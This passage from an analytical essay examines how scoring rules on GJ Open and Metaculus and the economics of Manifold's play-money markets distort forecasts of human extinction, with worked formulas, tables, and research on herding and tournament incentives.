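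In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't, it won't happen at all, and the question resolves No after a year. A forecaster enters *p* for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, their penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens. If it doesn't, they pay *p*² for only two weeks out of 52, and nothing for the other 50. The expected penalty is

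0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

The expected penalty is lowest at *p* = 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% and reports it has an expected penalty of 0.081. Reporting 74% instead reduces it to 0.026, a cut of more than two thirds. Subtracting the crowd's score, as GJ Open's leaderboards do, doesn't change the proof.

The general formula takes one more step. Let *t* be the chance of the early Yes and *i* the share of the question's scheduled life that comes before it. The expected penalty is then *t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*i* *p*². Its slope is −2*t*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *t*)*i* *p*, which is zero when

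*p* = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*i*)

When both are expressed as odds, the best report is the belief divided by *i*. In the example, the rule itself makes the Yes branch count 26 times as much, as if the forecaster had a *w* of 26. The table shows the best opening report for two beliefs.

| Share of the question's life before the early Yes | Believes 1% | Believes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1% | 10% |
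| One half | 2% | 18% |
| One tenth | 9% | 53% |
| 1/26 (two weeks in a year) | 21% | 74% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 92% |

Sempere and Lawsen also consider a two-year question with a 1% chance of a Yes on the first day. They give 99.86% as the best report, but this is an arithmetic slip. The formula gives about 88%, which is still a serious distortion.

The examples assume that all the risk comes at the start. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over 82 years, the distortion would be smaller but still large. An early day's forecast would count about eight times as much after a Yes in year ten as after a No, and about the same after a Yes in year 80 as after a No. For somebody forecasting a year after the question opens, a Yes counts about 4.4 times as much as a No when averaged over the remaining years, so their best report is about 33%.

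It is harder to say whether real forecasters respond to this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen point to a GJ Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The consensus forecast looked too high at the start, which is consistent with the formula. They doubt that anyone inflated their forecast on purpose and suggest that people may learn such habits from their scores without noticing. This is weak evidence, because it is only one question and an overreaction to the news would produce much the same curve.

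Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the original research programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, and that other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that the private platform used by its Superforecasters has a proper scoring rule.

Sempere and Lawsen propose the same remedy that Metaculus uses. If a question resolves 10% of the way through its scheduled duration, the platform should multiply the Brier score by 10%. They describe this as *not* truncating the participation rate, although Metaculus calls its own version truncation.

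### The same rule when a Yes leaves nobody to score

Suppose the early event in the example is human extinction. If it happens, the forecaster receives no penalty, so the first term of the sum disappears. The remaining term, 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*², is lowest at *p* = 0. With the same belief and dates, the forecaster now minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0% instead of the 74% that was best for an ordinary event.

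Both effects apply to a forecaster who places some value on points after extinction. Their best report has odds equal to the odds they believe multiplied by *w*/*i*. If *w* equaled *i*, here 1/26, the two distortions would cancel and the forecaster should report 10%. A larger *w* would raise the report and a smaller one would lower it. The cancellation would be a coincidence, so it can't be relied on, and it can't happen for people who care only about points, because their *w* is zero.

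The two incentives to misreport also differ greatly in strength. On the ordinary event, moving from 10% to 74% improves the expected score by about 0.056. On extinction, moving from 10% to 0% improves it by only about 0.0003, because an honest 10% is penalized so little over two weeks of a year. A forecaster with a mild preference for honesty would still report 10% on extinction, but might not on the ordinary event.

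This matters for catastrophes that leave most people alive. Sempere and Lawsen imagine that GJ Open had asked, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, how likely a nuclear exchange was in the next two years. An exchange would probably have come soon or not at all, so the scoring rule would have encouraged high forecasts. A question about human extinction in the same two years would have encouraged low forecasts.

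A reader might estimate how often nuclear war would kill everyone by dividing the probability of a war that causes extinction by the probability of any nuclear war. Suppose forecasters believed there was a 10% chance of war within two weeks and a 1% chance of a war that immediately caused extinction. The correct ratio is one in ten. If the questions ran for a year and forecasters cared only about their scores, they would report 74% and 0%, and the reader would conclude that nuclear war was very likely but had no chance of killing everyone.

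Metaculus has a real pair of questions of this kind. Alongside the 1% for extinction, the page for jzima's question listed a 33% chance that the human population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. Metaculus's zero scores remove the incentive to forecast too high on the population question, so only the extinction question has a distorted incentive. The ratio of the extinction figure to the population figure, about 3%, could therefore be too low because the extinction figure is too low, but the scoring rule gives no reason to think the population figure is too high.

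Closing questions early would also reduce the upward push on GJ Open. Once a question has stopped taking forecasts, a later Yes and a later No give the same weight to each day it was open, so only a Yes during the open period would still push reports upward. If a question about a 10% risk spread evenly to 2100 took forecasts for five months, the best report on the second day would be about 10.2%. On an extinction question, the best report for earning points would still be zero.

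### Does GJ Open still use it?

GJ Open still appears to use this rule. The FAQ that describes the participation rate is dated August 2023, two years after Sempere and Lawsen's paper, and was still online in December 2025. "Possible days" could conceivably mean days up to the scheduled end, which would make the rule proper, but the FAQ doesn't mention days after an early resolution. In Good Judgment's *Meet the Winners of the 2025 University Forecasting Challenge*, one winner credits a single question with over half of his "overall relative Brier score", so the leaderboard measure was in use that year. His remark doesn't show how GJ Open treats questions that resolve early.

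GJ Open also has a rule for questions that could stay open past the end of their *challenge*, or themed competition. If a question resolves before the challenge ends, usually because the event has happened, it counts towards that challenge's leaderboard. Otherwise GJ Open leaves it off that leaderboard and carries it over to a later challenge.

For a catastrophe with survivors, only a Yes can affect the current leaderboard, so a user who cares only about that leaderboard would do best to enter 100%. For extinction by 2100, no forecast could change anyone's rank until the last challenge of the century.

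## What does the price of a play-money extinction market measure?

Forecasters on Manifold, unlike those on Metaculus and GJ Open, can profit before anyone knows the answer. They trade shares, so someone who buys at a low price can sell at a higher one the same week. An extinction market can therefore reward people while they are alive, but it rewards them for predicting what other traders will do, which may have little to do with whether humanity survives.

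### What one trade does to a price

Manifold first matches a trade with other users' standing offers at a suitable price. The rest goes to an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares. One Yes share and one No share together always pay one mana, so the program can turn each mana it receives into one share of each kind. When someone spends mana on Yes, the program adds the new shares to its pool, then uses a formula to calculate how many Yes shares to give the buyer.

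Manifold's *Maniswap* introduces the formula through a simplified version, which keeps the number of Yes shares in the pool (*y*) times the number of No shares (*n*) constant. The market's probability is *n* / (*y* + *n*). A pool of 3 Yes and 2 No shares has a product of 6 and shows 40%. If a trader spends one mana on Yes, the pool grows to 4 Yes and 3 No shares, and the program gives the trader 2 Yes shares to bring the product back to 6. The pool then holds 2 Yes and 3 No shares, so one mana has moved the market from 40% to 60%.

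Moving the price takes more mana in a larger pool, and the same rule gives the amount. If *k* is the constant product, the odds of Yes are *n*/*y*, or *n*²/*k*, and spending *M* mana on Yes raises *n* by *M*. Raising the odds from A to B therefore costs √*k* × (√B − √A). In a pool that began with 100 shares of each kind, raising the price from 5% to 10% costs 10.4 mana.

Someone who disagrees has to spend 135.9 mana on No to return the price to 5%, about 13 times what it took to raise it. Each trader then holds 146.3 shares, and whoever is right collects 146.3 mana. This difference hardly matters for a football match, because the market resolves by the end of the weekend and a No buyer who was right gets the 136 mana back plus about 10 more, but in an extinction market the mana may be tied up for the rest of the century.

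Some extinction markets have very small pools. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* can pay out only after human extinction. In one copy of the page, eight people had traded 446 mana and OpenAI stood at 24%. In what appears to be a later copy, nine people had traded 496 mana and OpenAI stood at 48%. So about 50 mana of trading, a twentieth of what a new user gets free, was enough to double OpenAI's probability.

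### A market at 14%

James Dillard's market *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100* is much busier. In June 2026, *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing of Dillard's markets, showed it at 14%, with 814 traders. His next most popular market, on the 2026 NBA championship, had 266. The listing also shows 4.2 million beside the extinction market, presumably the amount of mana traded.

Dillard resolves his own market, and moderators can overrule a bad decision, but none of them would be there to enter a Yes.

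Another Manifold market, on extinction from any cause before 2030, resolves No if at least one biological human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030. An AI or a person's mind running on a computer doesn't count. The rules give no condition for Yes. A user called jack, who seems to have written them, explained in the comments that the omission was ironic and that the market should resolve Yes if everyone is dead, though jack couldn't promise that anyone would be able to resolve it.

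jack also found a way for Yes to pay. If every human had moved into a computer by 2030, no biological humans would remain, the market would resolve Yes, and the uploaded traders could collect their mana if Manifold still existed.

### Buying Yes to sell it

Without uploading, a Yes share on human extinction never pays out at resolution, but its owner can still sell it. Suppose the trader who spent 10.4 mana to raise the price from 5% to 10% waits until an alarming news story brings in other buyers, who push the price to 20%. The trader's 146 shares are now worth 29 mana on paper. Selling them all pushes the price down to 8.6% and brings in 19.4 mana, so the trader makes a profit of 9 mana even if the risk of extinction has not changed.

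That profit comes from the people who bought Yes later. To profit themselves, they must sell to still later buyers, and whoever holds the shares last gets nothing. If every trader cared only about mana, and knew that the others did too, nobody would be willing to buy last. Nobody would then want to buy second to last either, and the price would fall towards zero. The formula for *w* gave the same answer for a forecaster who places no value on points after extinction.

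The price stays above zero because some people buy Yes for reasons other than profit, perhaps to state a belief, raise an alarm or join a joke. Speculators in Yes are trying to predict how many of these buyers will turn up and how worried they will be.

Kendiukhov's list, *AI Doom Markets*, includes a market that is explicitly about opinion. Traders bet on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone, will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that this will happen within a year of the claim. Traders who bet that he will could win up to a year before the extinction he predicts.

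### Buying No and waiting

Shares in "No" do pay at resolution, but the wait makes them a poor investment. A "No" share bought for 0.90 mana in December 2026 pays 1 mana at the end of 2100, a return of about 0.14% a year. The table shows the annual return for other prices and dates, assuming that humanity survives.

| Price of Yes in December 2026 | Ends 2027 | Ends 2030 | Ends 2036 | Ends 2100 |
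|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 11% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 25% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 0.30% |
| 50% | 100% | 19% | 7.2% | 0.94% |

With Dillard's market at 14%, buying No returns about 0.2% a year. Even at 50%, it would return less than 1% a year. So even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive, and therefore that the price is far too high, has better uses for their mana.

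For a trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, holding No until the end of 2030 is worthwhile only if Yes is priced above 18%. For holding No until the end of 2100, the threshold is 97%. Below these prices, a trader who plans to hold until resolution has no reason to sell Yes, however overpriced it is.

Active traders may expect much more than 5%. One who commented on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), an announcement about loans, had been making about 4,000 mana a month on a net worth of roughly 121,000, or about 3.3% a month. The profit came mostly from US politics, with heavy use of loans. At that rate, a No share for the end of 2030 becomes attractive only once Yes passes 79%. The same trader complained of having no free mana to take a return of more than 5% on a three-year market.

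A No holder can also sell early. If other traders bring the price down from 14% to 5% within a year, someone who bought No at 0.86 can sell at about 0.95 for a 10% profit. But this depends on other traders correcting the price soon, and they face the same poor returns. A trader who buys No for a quick profit is therefore also betting on other traders' later opinions.

Without a Yes payout, traders also lack the usual way to keep related prices consistent. In the comments on the 2030 market, jack noted that its price was lower than the price of a market on extinction by AI alone, apparently for the same date. Those prices are inconsistent because extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause.

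Suppose the prices were 10% for extinction from any cause and 14% for extinction from AI. With ordinary events, a trader would buy Yes on the broad question for 0.10 and No on the narrow one for 0.86. The pair costs 0.96 and pays at least 1. With extinction, the 0.10 spent on Yes is wasted, because only the No share can pay its owner. The trader does better to buy No alone, so nobody buys the Yes shares that would raise the price of the broad question. jack blamed the gap on people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general one, and on "misaligned incentives".

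### Loans, interest, subsidies and cancellation

Manifold offers loans to make long markets more attractive. Each day, users can borrow between 1% and 3% of the value of their positions, interest-free, up to the amount they originally paid. They repay the loan when they sell or when the market resolves. At 1% a day, a user who bought No on extinction by 2100 would have borrowed back the stake after roughly 100 days and could use it elsewhere for the next 73 years.

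Limits on borrowing prevent most people from doing this on a large scale. Loans on one market can't exceed 5% of a user's equity, meaning the value of their positions minus what they owe. Their total loans can't exceed 100% of their equity unless they have a more expensive subscription. Once a user reaches the overall limit, a loan on an extinction market takes the place of a loan on something that resolves next month. Irigi, another trader who commented on the announcement, thought that this limit "just pushes people to invest in short term markets". Markets with ten or fewer traders don't qualify for loans, which rules out the market about which organization will be to blame.

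Subscribers can also borrow on margin at 0.03% a day, or 11.6% a year with compounding. Borrowing at that rate to buy No would make no sense when Yes stands at 5% for the end of 2030, because No would return only 1.3% a year.

Free loans also help Yes buyers. Someone who spends 10 mana on Yes can borrow it back over a few months and owes it only when the market resolves. They take the loss in 2100 if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, there is nobody to repay. For a user below the borrowing limits, betting on extinction therefore costs almost nothing for as long as they are likely to care.

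In January 2026 Manifold also tried paying 5% annual interest on positions, but soon stopped because users were creating fake markets to collect it. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay on Substack, argues for interest over loans because a loan never covers the whole cost of a bet and arrives after the trader has paid, while interest can compensate for the wait so that a bet at fair odds remains fair. The counterargument, from a discussion on Manifold, is that interest would create enormous amounts of mana, while loans create some only when an account goes bankrupt. And since anyone can open a market about anything, paying interest on bets is close to paying it on idle balances.

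Loans and interest would not make an extinction market's price reflect traders' beliefs more accurately, even if they worked perfectly. The long wait for a payout discourages traders from buying No, which keeps the price up. Yes buyers could not collect after extinction, so traders also avoid buying Yes, which keeps the price down. Loans and interest address only the wait. If the wait no longer discouraged them, traders who cared only about mana would sell Yes down to almost zero, whatever they believed about extinction.

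Anyone can subsidize a market by adding mana to its pool, but this doesn't raise the percentage return from correcting the price. A larger pool increases the profit and also makes the price harder to move. With a pool ten times as large as in the earlier example, a trader who brought the price from 10% down to 5% would gain 104 mana instead of 10.4, but would have to put up 1,359 mana instead of 136. The return would still be less than 8% over 74 years. Whoever adds the mana can't withdraw it and gets back whatever is left when the market resolves.

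A market can also be cancelled, which Manifold calls resolving to N/A. Traders then get their stakes back and lose any profit they made by selling earlier, so a trader who sold Yes at a profit in 2027 would have to give the profit back if a moderator cancelled the extinction market in 2050. Only Manifold's moderators and staff can cancel markets, and Manifold tells creators not to count on a cancellation.

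Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason* offers a choice of explanations and resolves N/A if humanity has died out. This rule suits the question because traders need only consider futures in which someone can pay them. It wouldn't help a yes/no market on extinction, which could then resolve only to No or N/A.

### A poll weighted by mana?

A reader of Kendiukhov's list pointed out that traders in many of its markets can't benefit from a Yes resolution, and said that the markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls". The reader thought this interesting but advised interpreting the results carefully.

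The description fits the people who buy Yes to state a belief. It also matters who has the mana. Users earn it by trading well, but also by making a prediction every day, opening markets and recruiting friends, with 1,000 mana for each friend they recruit. They can also buy it with real money. Even when a large balance reflects skill, the skill may be in predicting US politics or basketball, which has no obvious bearing on extinction.

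A market price also differs from the average opinion that a poll gives. If ten people think the chance of extinction is 5% and one thinks it is 10%, a poll gives 5.5%. In the pool of 100 shares, the one pessimist can set the price at 10% for 10.4 mana, and it stays there until someone ties up 136 mana to bring it back down. At prices this low, a small group willing to lose mana can outweigh a much larger group that isn't. Some users have complained that a few rich traders hold extinction markets at the level they want.

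This pushes the price up, while the missing Yes payout pushes it down, so a reader can't tell from the mechanism alone whether 14% is above or below what the traders believe. The number of traders doesn't help much, because Dillard's 814 presumably includes everyone who ever placed a bet, even people who sold their shares long ago.

One reply is that people who bet play money for fun have little reason to be strategic. Buying Yes with real money would mean giving savings away, but somebody who believes in a 14% risk can bet mana on it, enjoy the argument and lose nothing that matters. Some traders do seem to approach the question this way. One of them, jack, defended a forecast of more than a few per cent for extinction by 2030 by multiplying five Metaculus figures, for steps from the arrival of AI to the death of the last survivors. This gave 3.6%, and jack thought the true figure was higher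 because the steps were correlated. The hope of a payout can't explain this work, because a Yes share can't pay.

But many users have fun by winning mana. Hakari, commenting on the loan announcement, called the struggle to make good trading decisions "part of the charm of Manifold". Irigi used mana to track how well they were predicting and would have been equally happy with 100,000 or a million, as long as the total was growing. The trader who had earned 4,000 mana a month came to the site "to have fun and de-stress", but also kept a minimum expected profit, which they raised from 1.8% to 4% when loans became scarce. Because these users enjoy making a profit, they would avoid a No share that returns 0.2% a year or a Yes share that returns nothing.

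So the poll probably underrepresents careful traders, whose participation is the usual reason for trusting a market, and overrepresents people who want to express a view about extinction. Their answers may well be sincere, but a reader can't treat the price as an average of what Manifold's users believe.

### Football with and without money

Play money can work very well on other questions. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared prices on the results of American football games during the 2003–04 season from TradeSports, where traders used real money, and NewsFutures, where they used play money. They found that the play-money prices were as accurate as the real-money ones.

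The prices also did well against individual forecasters. Siemroth describes a contest that season in which participants gave probabilities for the games and were scored with a quadratic rule, like the Brier score. Two mock entrants that copied the prices from the two markets placed 6th and 8th among almost 2,000 participants.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suspected that two effects had cancelled each other out. Real money may give people more reason to look for information, while play-money markets may combine it better, since people can get rich in play money only by trading well. The second effect is weaker on Manifold, where users can buy mana and collect it for daily visits.

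Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) later found, in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money Versus Play-Money Prediction Markets*, that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money ones on events outside sport. Football may have been an easy case for play money, because fans follow it closely for pleasure and anyone can look up the bookmakers' odds.

An extinction market lacks most of what made the football markets work. Football traders learn the result within days, and those who were wrong lose money to those who were right, so better forecasters gain influence on prices over a season. Traders also have a reason to bet against an overpriced team, since a share bought at 0.95 that pays 1 on Sunday earns 5% in a week. A share against extinction by 2100 bought at the same price earns 0.07% a year, and no mana passes from bad forecasters to good ones until the end of the century.

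To support its claim that play money works, Manifold cites its record of resolved markets and examples such as sports betting and forecasting inside companies like Google. Traders can find out who was right in all of these cases. Barring the upload scenario, every extinction market in Manifold's record will have resolved No, so the record could show that traders overestimated the risk but never that they underestimated it.

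### Prices on everything else

In theory, extinction can also distort markets on other subjects if it might happen before they resolve. Suppose a market pays if a fair die shows 4, 5 or 6, and everyone dies if it shows 1. A trader who cares only about mana can ignore the 1, because neither winning nor losing would matter then. Three of the other five faces win, so the trader will pay up to 0.60 for a share, even though the chance of a 4, 5 or 6 is 50%.

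The general rule is that the price drifts from the probability of an event towards its probability *given survival*. Let *x* be the overall chance that humanity dies out before the market pays, and *x*(E) the chance of this if event E happens. A trader who counts gains and losses only if humanity survives will pay up to

P(E) × (1 − *x*(E)) / (1 − *x*)

If E is extinction itself, *x*(E) is 1 and the price is zero, as it was for the point-maximiser. The market overprices events that make survival more likely and underprices events that make it less likely.

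The effect is tiny on most markets because they resolve soon. Suppose a treaty has a 40% chance of being signed this year, and extinction this year has a 1% chance overall but half that if the treaty is signed. The price should be 40.2%. If the market instead runs to 2100, with the same 40% chance of the treaty being signed and a chance of extinction of 10% overall and 5% with the treaty, the price should be 42.2%. An extinction after the market resolves doesn't affect the price, even if the event being forecast caused it.

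The model also assumes that the stake would be worthless to the trader if humanity died out. But a trader who buys a share gives up mana they could have enjoyed while alive. If they count that loss in full, they will buy Yes on the die only below 50% and No only when Yes is above 67%, so any price in between can persist. Free loans make the trader behave more like the one in the original model, because they return the stake early and delay the loss until the market resolves.

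The distortion is largest for disasters that few people would survive. Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to occur within three months, stood at 5% with seven traders. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. He therefore thought the market was about the narrower, less likely case in which AI kills half a billion people and Manifold can still pay out.

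Suppose a trader agrees with him and puts the chance of such a disaster at 10%, with nine in ten leaving no survivors. The chance of a disaster with survivors is then 1%, and the chance that humanity survives is 91%. The trader will therefore pay no more than 1.1% (1/91) for Yes, about a ninth of the 10% they believe.

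## What do status and reputation reward before the answer is known?

A trader who buys Yes on extinction can profit only by selling to a later buyer, and a Metaculus user has to live to the end of the century to get points from the 2100 question. But someone who writes a sharp comment about engineered pandemics can win other forecasters' respect the same day, and can enjoy it whatever happens in 2100.

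Reporting a 2100 forecast slightly different from what you believe is hardly worth the effort if the reward is points, because a user has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever enjoying them. Users can enjoy status before the question resolves, so it could easily matter more than points on an extinction question.

### Medals that don't need an answer

Metaculus ranks users for accuracy in two ways. Its Baseline Accuracy leaderboard adds up a user's Baseline scores over all the questions in a period, so answering more questions usually helps. Its Peer Accuracy leaderboard divides the sum of a user's Peer scores by the sum of their *coverage*, which is the share of each question's lifetime during which they had an active forecast. When Metaculus first tried ranking people by a plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky, so it now treats any total coverage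 below 30 as 30.

Leaderboard periods last 1, 2, 5, 10 or more years, and a question counts only if it resolves within 100 days of the period's end. The question about extinction by 2100 therefore can't count until the end of the century. Even then, the 10.4 Peer points that a user gains by entering 0.1% instead of 10% would shrink to at most 0.35 on the Peer leaderboard, which divides a user's points by at least 30.

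Metaculus has also considered how forecasters can look good too early. For example, ten five-year questions might each have an even chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolve No at the end. An optimist who enters 99% on all of them will look brilliant next week, when five have resolved, all of them Yes. To prevent this, Metaculus keeps each question in its original period even if it closes early. No rule stops people from giving informal credit, though, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% can seem a little more right each year that humanity survives.

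The other medals are awarded every year, whether or not a question has resolved. For comments, Metaculus uses an h-index, a measure borrowed from academic publishing. An h-index of 10 means that a user wrote at least ten comments with at least ten upvotes each. For question writing, the h-index is based on each question's number of forecasters divided by ten. Somebody whose 20 long-term questions each attract 200 forecasters every year would score 20 every year. A single extinction question can add at most one to the whole-number index, however many people answer it.

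The quickest formal reward on an extinction question goes to comments that readers like, which may be healthy. Where there is prize money, sharing a good argument helps one's rivals, and Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who had commented less over time after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". The 2100 question has no prize, so forecasters don't have that reason to withhold arguments. But an upvote shows only that a reader, who doesn't know the answer either, found a comment insightful.

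### Copying the crowd

A leaderboard that adds up scores rewards people for answering every question, and the quickest way to do that is to copy other people's forecasts. Metaculus acknowledges that a user could get decent scores by always copying the community prediction, because it is usually better than most of the forecasts that go into it.

Sempere and Lawsen prove a version of this for leaderboards that subtract the average Brier score of everyone on the question. Suppose two forecasters say 0% and 20%, and a third, who knows nothing about the subject, copies their average of 10%. If the answer is No, the first two get penalties of 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02, and the copier gets 0.01. If the answer is Yes, the first two get 1 and 0.64, which average 0.82, and the copier gets 0.81. Either way, the copier's penalty is 0.01 lower than the other two's average. Copying a median, which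 Metaculus displays, isn't guaranteed to beat the average but tends to do well.

Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, defended the older points system by arguing that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions. *Mantic Monday* adds that people who answer questions in bulk do best by repeating the existing number, which leaves the forecast unchanged. The column concedes that this makes the number look more solid than it is, as if a thousand people had each arrived at 35.8% on their own.

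A second drawback seems worse for extinction questions. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who copy to save time also tend not to come back, so their old forecasts slow the crowd's response to news. If 60 of 100 users copied 1% from the screen and the other 40 now believe 5%, an ordinary median stays at 1%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which helps, but little reminds the 60 to return when a question has no result due for decades.

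Metaculus's main defence is to hide the community prediction when a question opens, by default for two or three days. On some tournament questions, this hidden period can count for half or all of a user's coverage. For the 2100 question, the hidden period presumably ended in 2017, so nearly everyone who has answered since could see the community prediction first.

### A title earned on other questions

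Forecasters can't earn the Superforecaster title by answering extinction questions. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) report in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that the Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% the title and full travel costs to a superforecaster conference. Sempere and Lawsen add that the title brings prestige and helps careers, and that trying to finish in the top 2% is a different aim from trying to be accurate.

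Superforecasters have been asked about extinction, for example in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. They earned their reputation on questions such as elections and ceasefires, and the result of an extinction question can't raise or lower it during their working lives. Their standing can still change depending on what clients, colleagues and readers think of their forecasts.

### Looking well informed

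The economists Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) concluded in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* that forecasters have a reason to misreport even if clients reward only a reputation for accurate information.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and one forecaster's private research points to 4%. If the public expectation and the research are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who trust the forecaster can work out from that 3% that the research pointed to 4%. When the growth figure comes out, they compare it with 4% to judge how good the research was.

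The forecaster expects growth of 3%, so they expect the research to look a full point off. If they announce 2.5% instead, clients will infer that the research pointed to 3%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects. So a forecaster whose clients expect honesty should move towards what everyone already thinks, which economists call *herding*.

Clients who understand that forecasters shade their forecasts stop taking those forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the forecasts are then no longer shaded on average, but vague. A forecaster can credibly tell clients whether the research came out above or below the public view, but not by how much.

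All this assumes that the growth figure comes out. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, also consider what would happen if it never did. Forecasters who cared only about reputation would then always repeat the public view, because clients would always take unusual information for bad information. In the example, clients who believed that the research had pointed to 4% could compare that figure only with their own revised guess of 3%, so the research would seem to be off by one percentage point. Research that pointed to 2% would match their guess exactly.

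An extinction question comes close to this case, because even humanity's survival gives little evidence about which forecasters were right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. An observer thinks they are equally likely to be right and that any risk is spread evenly over the period. After ten years of survival, the observer should think it 50.3% likely that the first forecaster is right. If humanity survives to 2100, that probability should be 52.4%. Forecasters who herd on extinction may therefore never be embarrassed by the result, as some eventually are on ordinary questions.

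The model describes forecasts of quantities like economic growth, so it applies to the probability of a single event only by analogy. Even for the kind of forecasting it describes, the evidence is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues describe two studies in which financial analysts gave too much weight to their private information, which is the opposite of herding, and another, on stock recommendations, whose results fit herding. They also cite studies in which analysts herded more when they had less experience and when the date they were forecasting was further off. Both findings fit the theory, and if the second holds over decades, forecasts to 2100 would be particularly prone to herding.

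In a laboratory experiment, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (*Looking into Crystal Balls*) asked people to report to evaluators who could check the report against the truth. Reporters were more honest when the truth was more uncertain beforehand and when the evaluators expected honesty. The effect of uncertainty gives some hope for honest forecasts of extinction, where people disagree widely, but the evaluators in the experiment could always see the answer.

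### Standing out to win

Competition instead pushes forecasters away from the crowd, because in a contest with one prize, a forecaster gains most by being right when few others are. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that moving slightly away from the crowd reduces accuracy very little but leaves noticeably fewer people to share the prize with. A forecaster who expects 3% growth when the crowd expects 2% should therefore announce more than 3%. Similarly, Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who gives probabilities and wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

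Witkowski and colleagues give an example of two competing forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they instead report more than 90%, they win whenever it does happen, which they think is 80% likely. For extinction, the same incentive pushes reports down. If the two forecasters believe the chance is 2% and 1%, the first wins with an honest report only if humanity dies out, but wins with a report below 1% if humanity survives. In ordinary contests, some people bet on a long shot because being right would make them famous, but correctly predicting extinction can't bring fame because nobody would be left to recognise it.

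Contestants do behave strategically when it helps them win. The data-science site Kaggle runs a yearly competition to predict college basketball results. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecasting tournament to estimate how much a forecaster can gain by distorting forecasts. The tournament had five questions about quantities, scored by Metaculus's rule. One predictor knew the true probability distribution behind every question and faced 30 rivals who guessed at it with errors. Over 5,000 simulated tournaments, honest forecasts put this predictor in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected by chance among 31 equal players. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting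 two raised it to 17.3%.

Distorting one question gains a forecaster about two thirds as much as perfect knowledge would. This estimate may be slightly too high, because 16.2% was the best result among the many distortions tested, and each result has a random error of about half a percentage point. The incentive to distort a question also shrank quickly as questions were added, and was much smaller with around ten.

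They also simulated ten yes/no questions. The most successful entrants were skilled forecasters who changed their forecast on the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly came last, behind even the unskilled group, whose larger errors sometimes improved their scores.

An extinction question is a poor choice for a forecaster who gambles on an extreme forecast to win a prize. Moving from 1% to 0% barely separates the forecaster from the crowd, and moving to 100% wins only if humanity goes extinct, when nobody could award the prize. Reputation can still lead people to exaggerate, but the reward would have to come from the attention they get now.

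Metaculus's cash tournaments pay more than the top three forecasters. Metaculus considered sharing prizes in proportion to scores, but found that everyone got a very small portion. It chose instead to square the scores, which favours the best forecasters but also rewards some risk-taking. A certain total of 100 points squares to 10,000, while an even chance of 50 or 150 points averages 12,500 after squaring. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, without a random element, no rule can both give the prize to one winner and always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which better scores improve the odds of winning. The organisers would still need to know the outcome before drawing the winner.

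### Sober or serious?

Whether reputation pushes an extinction forecast up or down depends on who will judge it. To generalist forecasters, who have seen many alarming predictions fail, a figure of 20% may look naive and 0.5% sober. People who work on the dangers of AI may see 20% as a sign that a forecaster takes the arguments seriously, and 0.5% as a sign that the forecaster hasn't thought about them. If people in both groups shade their forecasts towards what their colleagues expect, the forecasts within each group become more alike and the gap between the groups widens.

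This is plausible but still conjecture. The same pattern would appear if everyone were honest, because people who read the same things and talk to each other tend to reach similar conclusions. Marinovic and colleagues warn against taking closely bunched forecasts as proof of herding. Honest forecasters with little private information also stay near the common view, and nobody has much private information about extinction in 2090. Some forecasters also don't conform. In Good Judgment's project on long-term risks, a lone forecaster gave 55%.

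It also matters whether others can see who made which forecast. Sempere and Lawsen say that GJ Open users can see each other's probabilities. Where a site publishes only the combined forecast, a user can enter 20% without colleagues knowing, so the pressure falls mainly on people who explain their forecasts under their own names.

Marinovic and colleagues discuss comparing anonymous surveys of economic forecasters with surveys that name them. A platform could run a similar test by putting the same extinction question to two randomly chosen groups and publishing the names of only one. If generalists gave lower estimates when named and AI researchers gave higher ones, the effect would be hard to explain by honest disagreement.

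### Forecasting to change a decision

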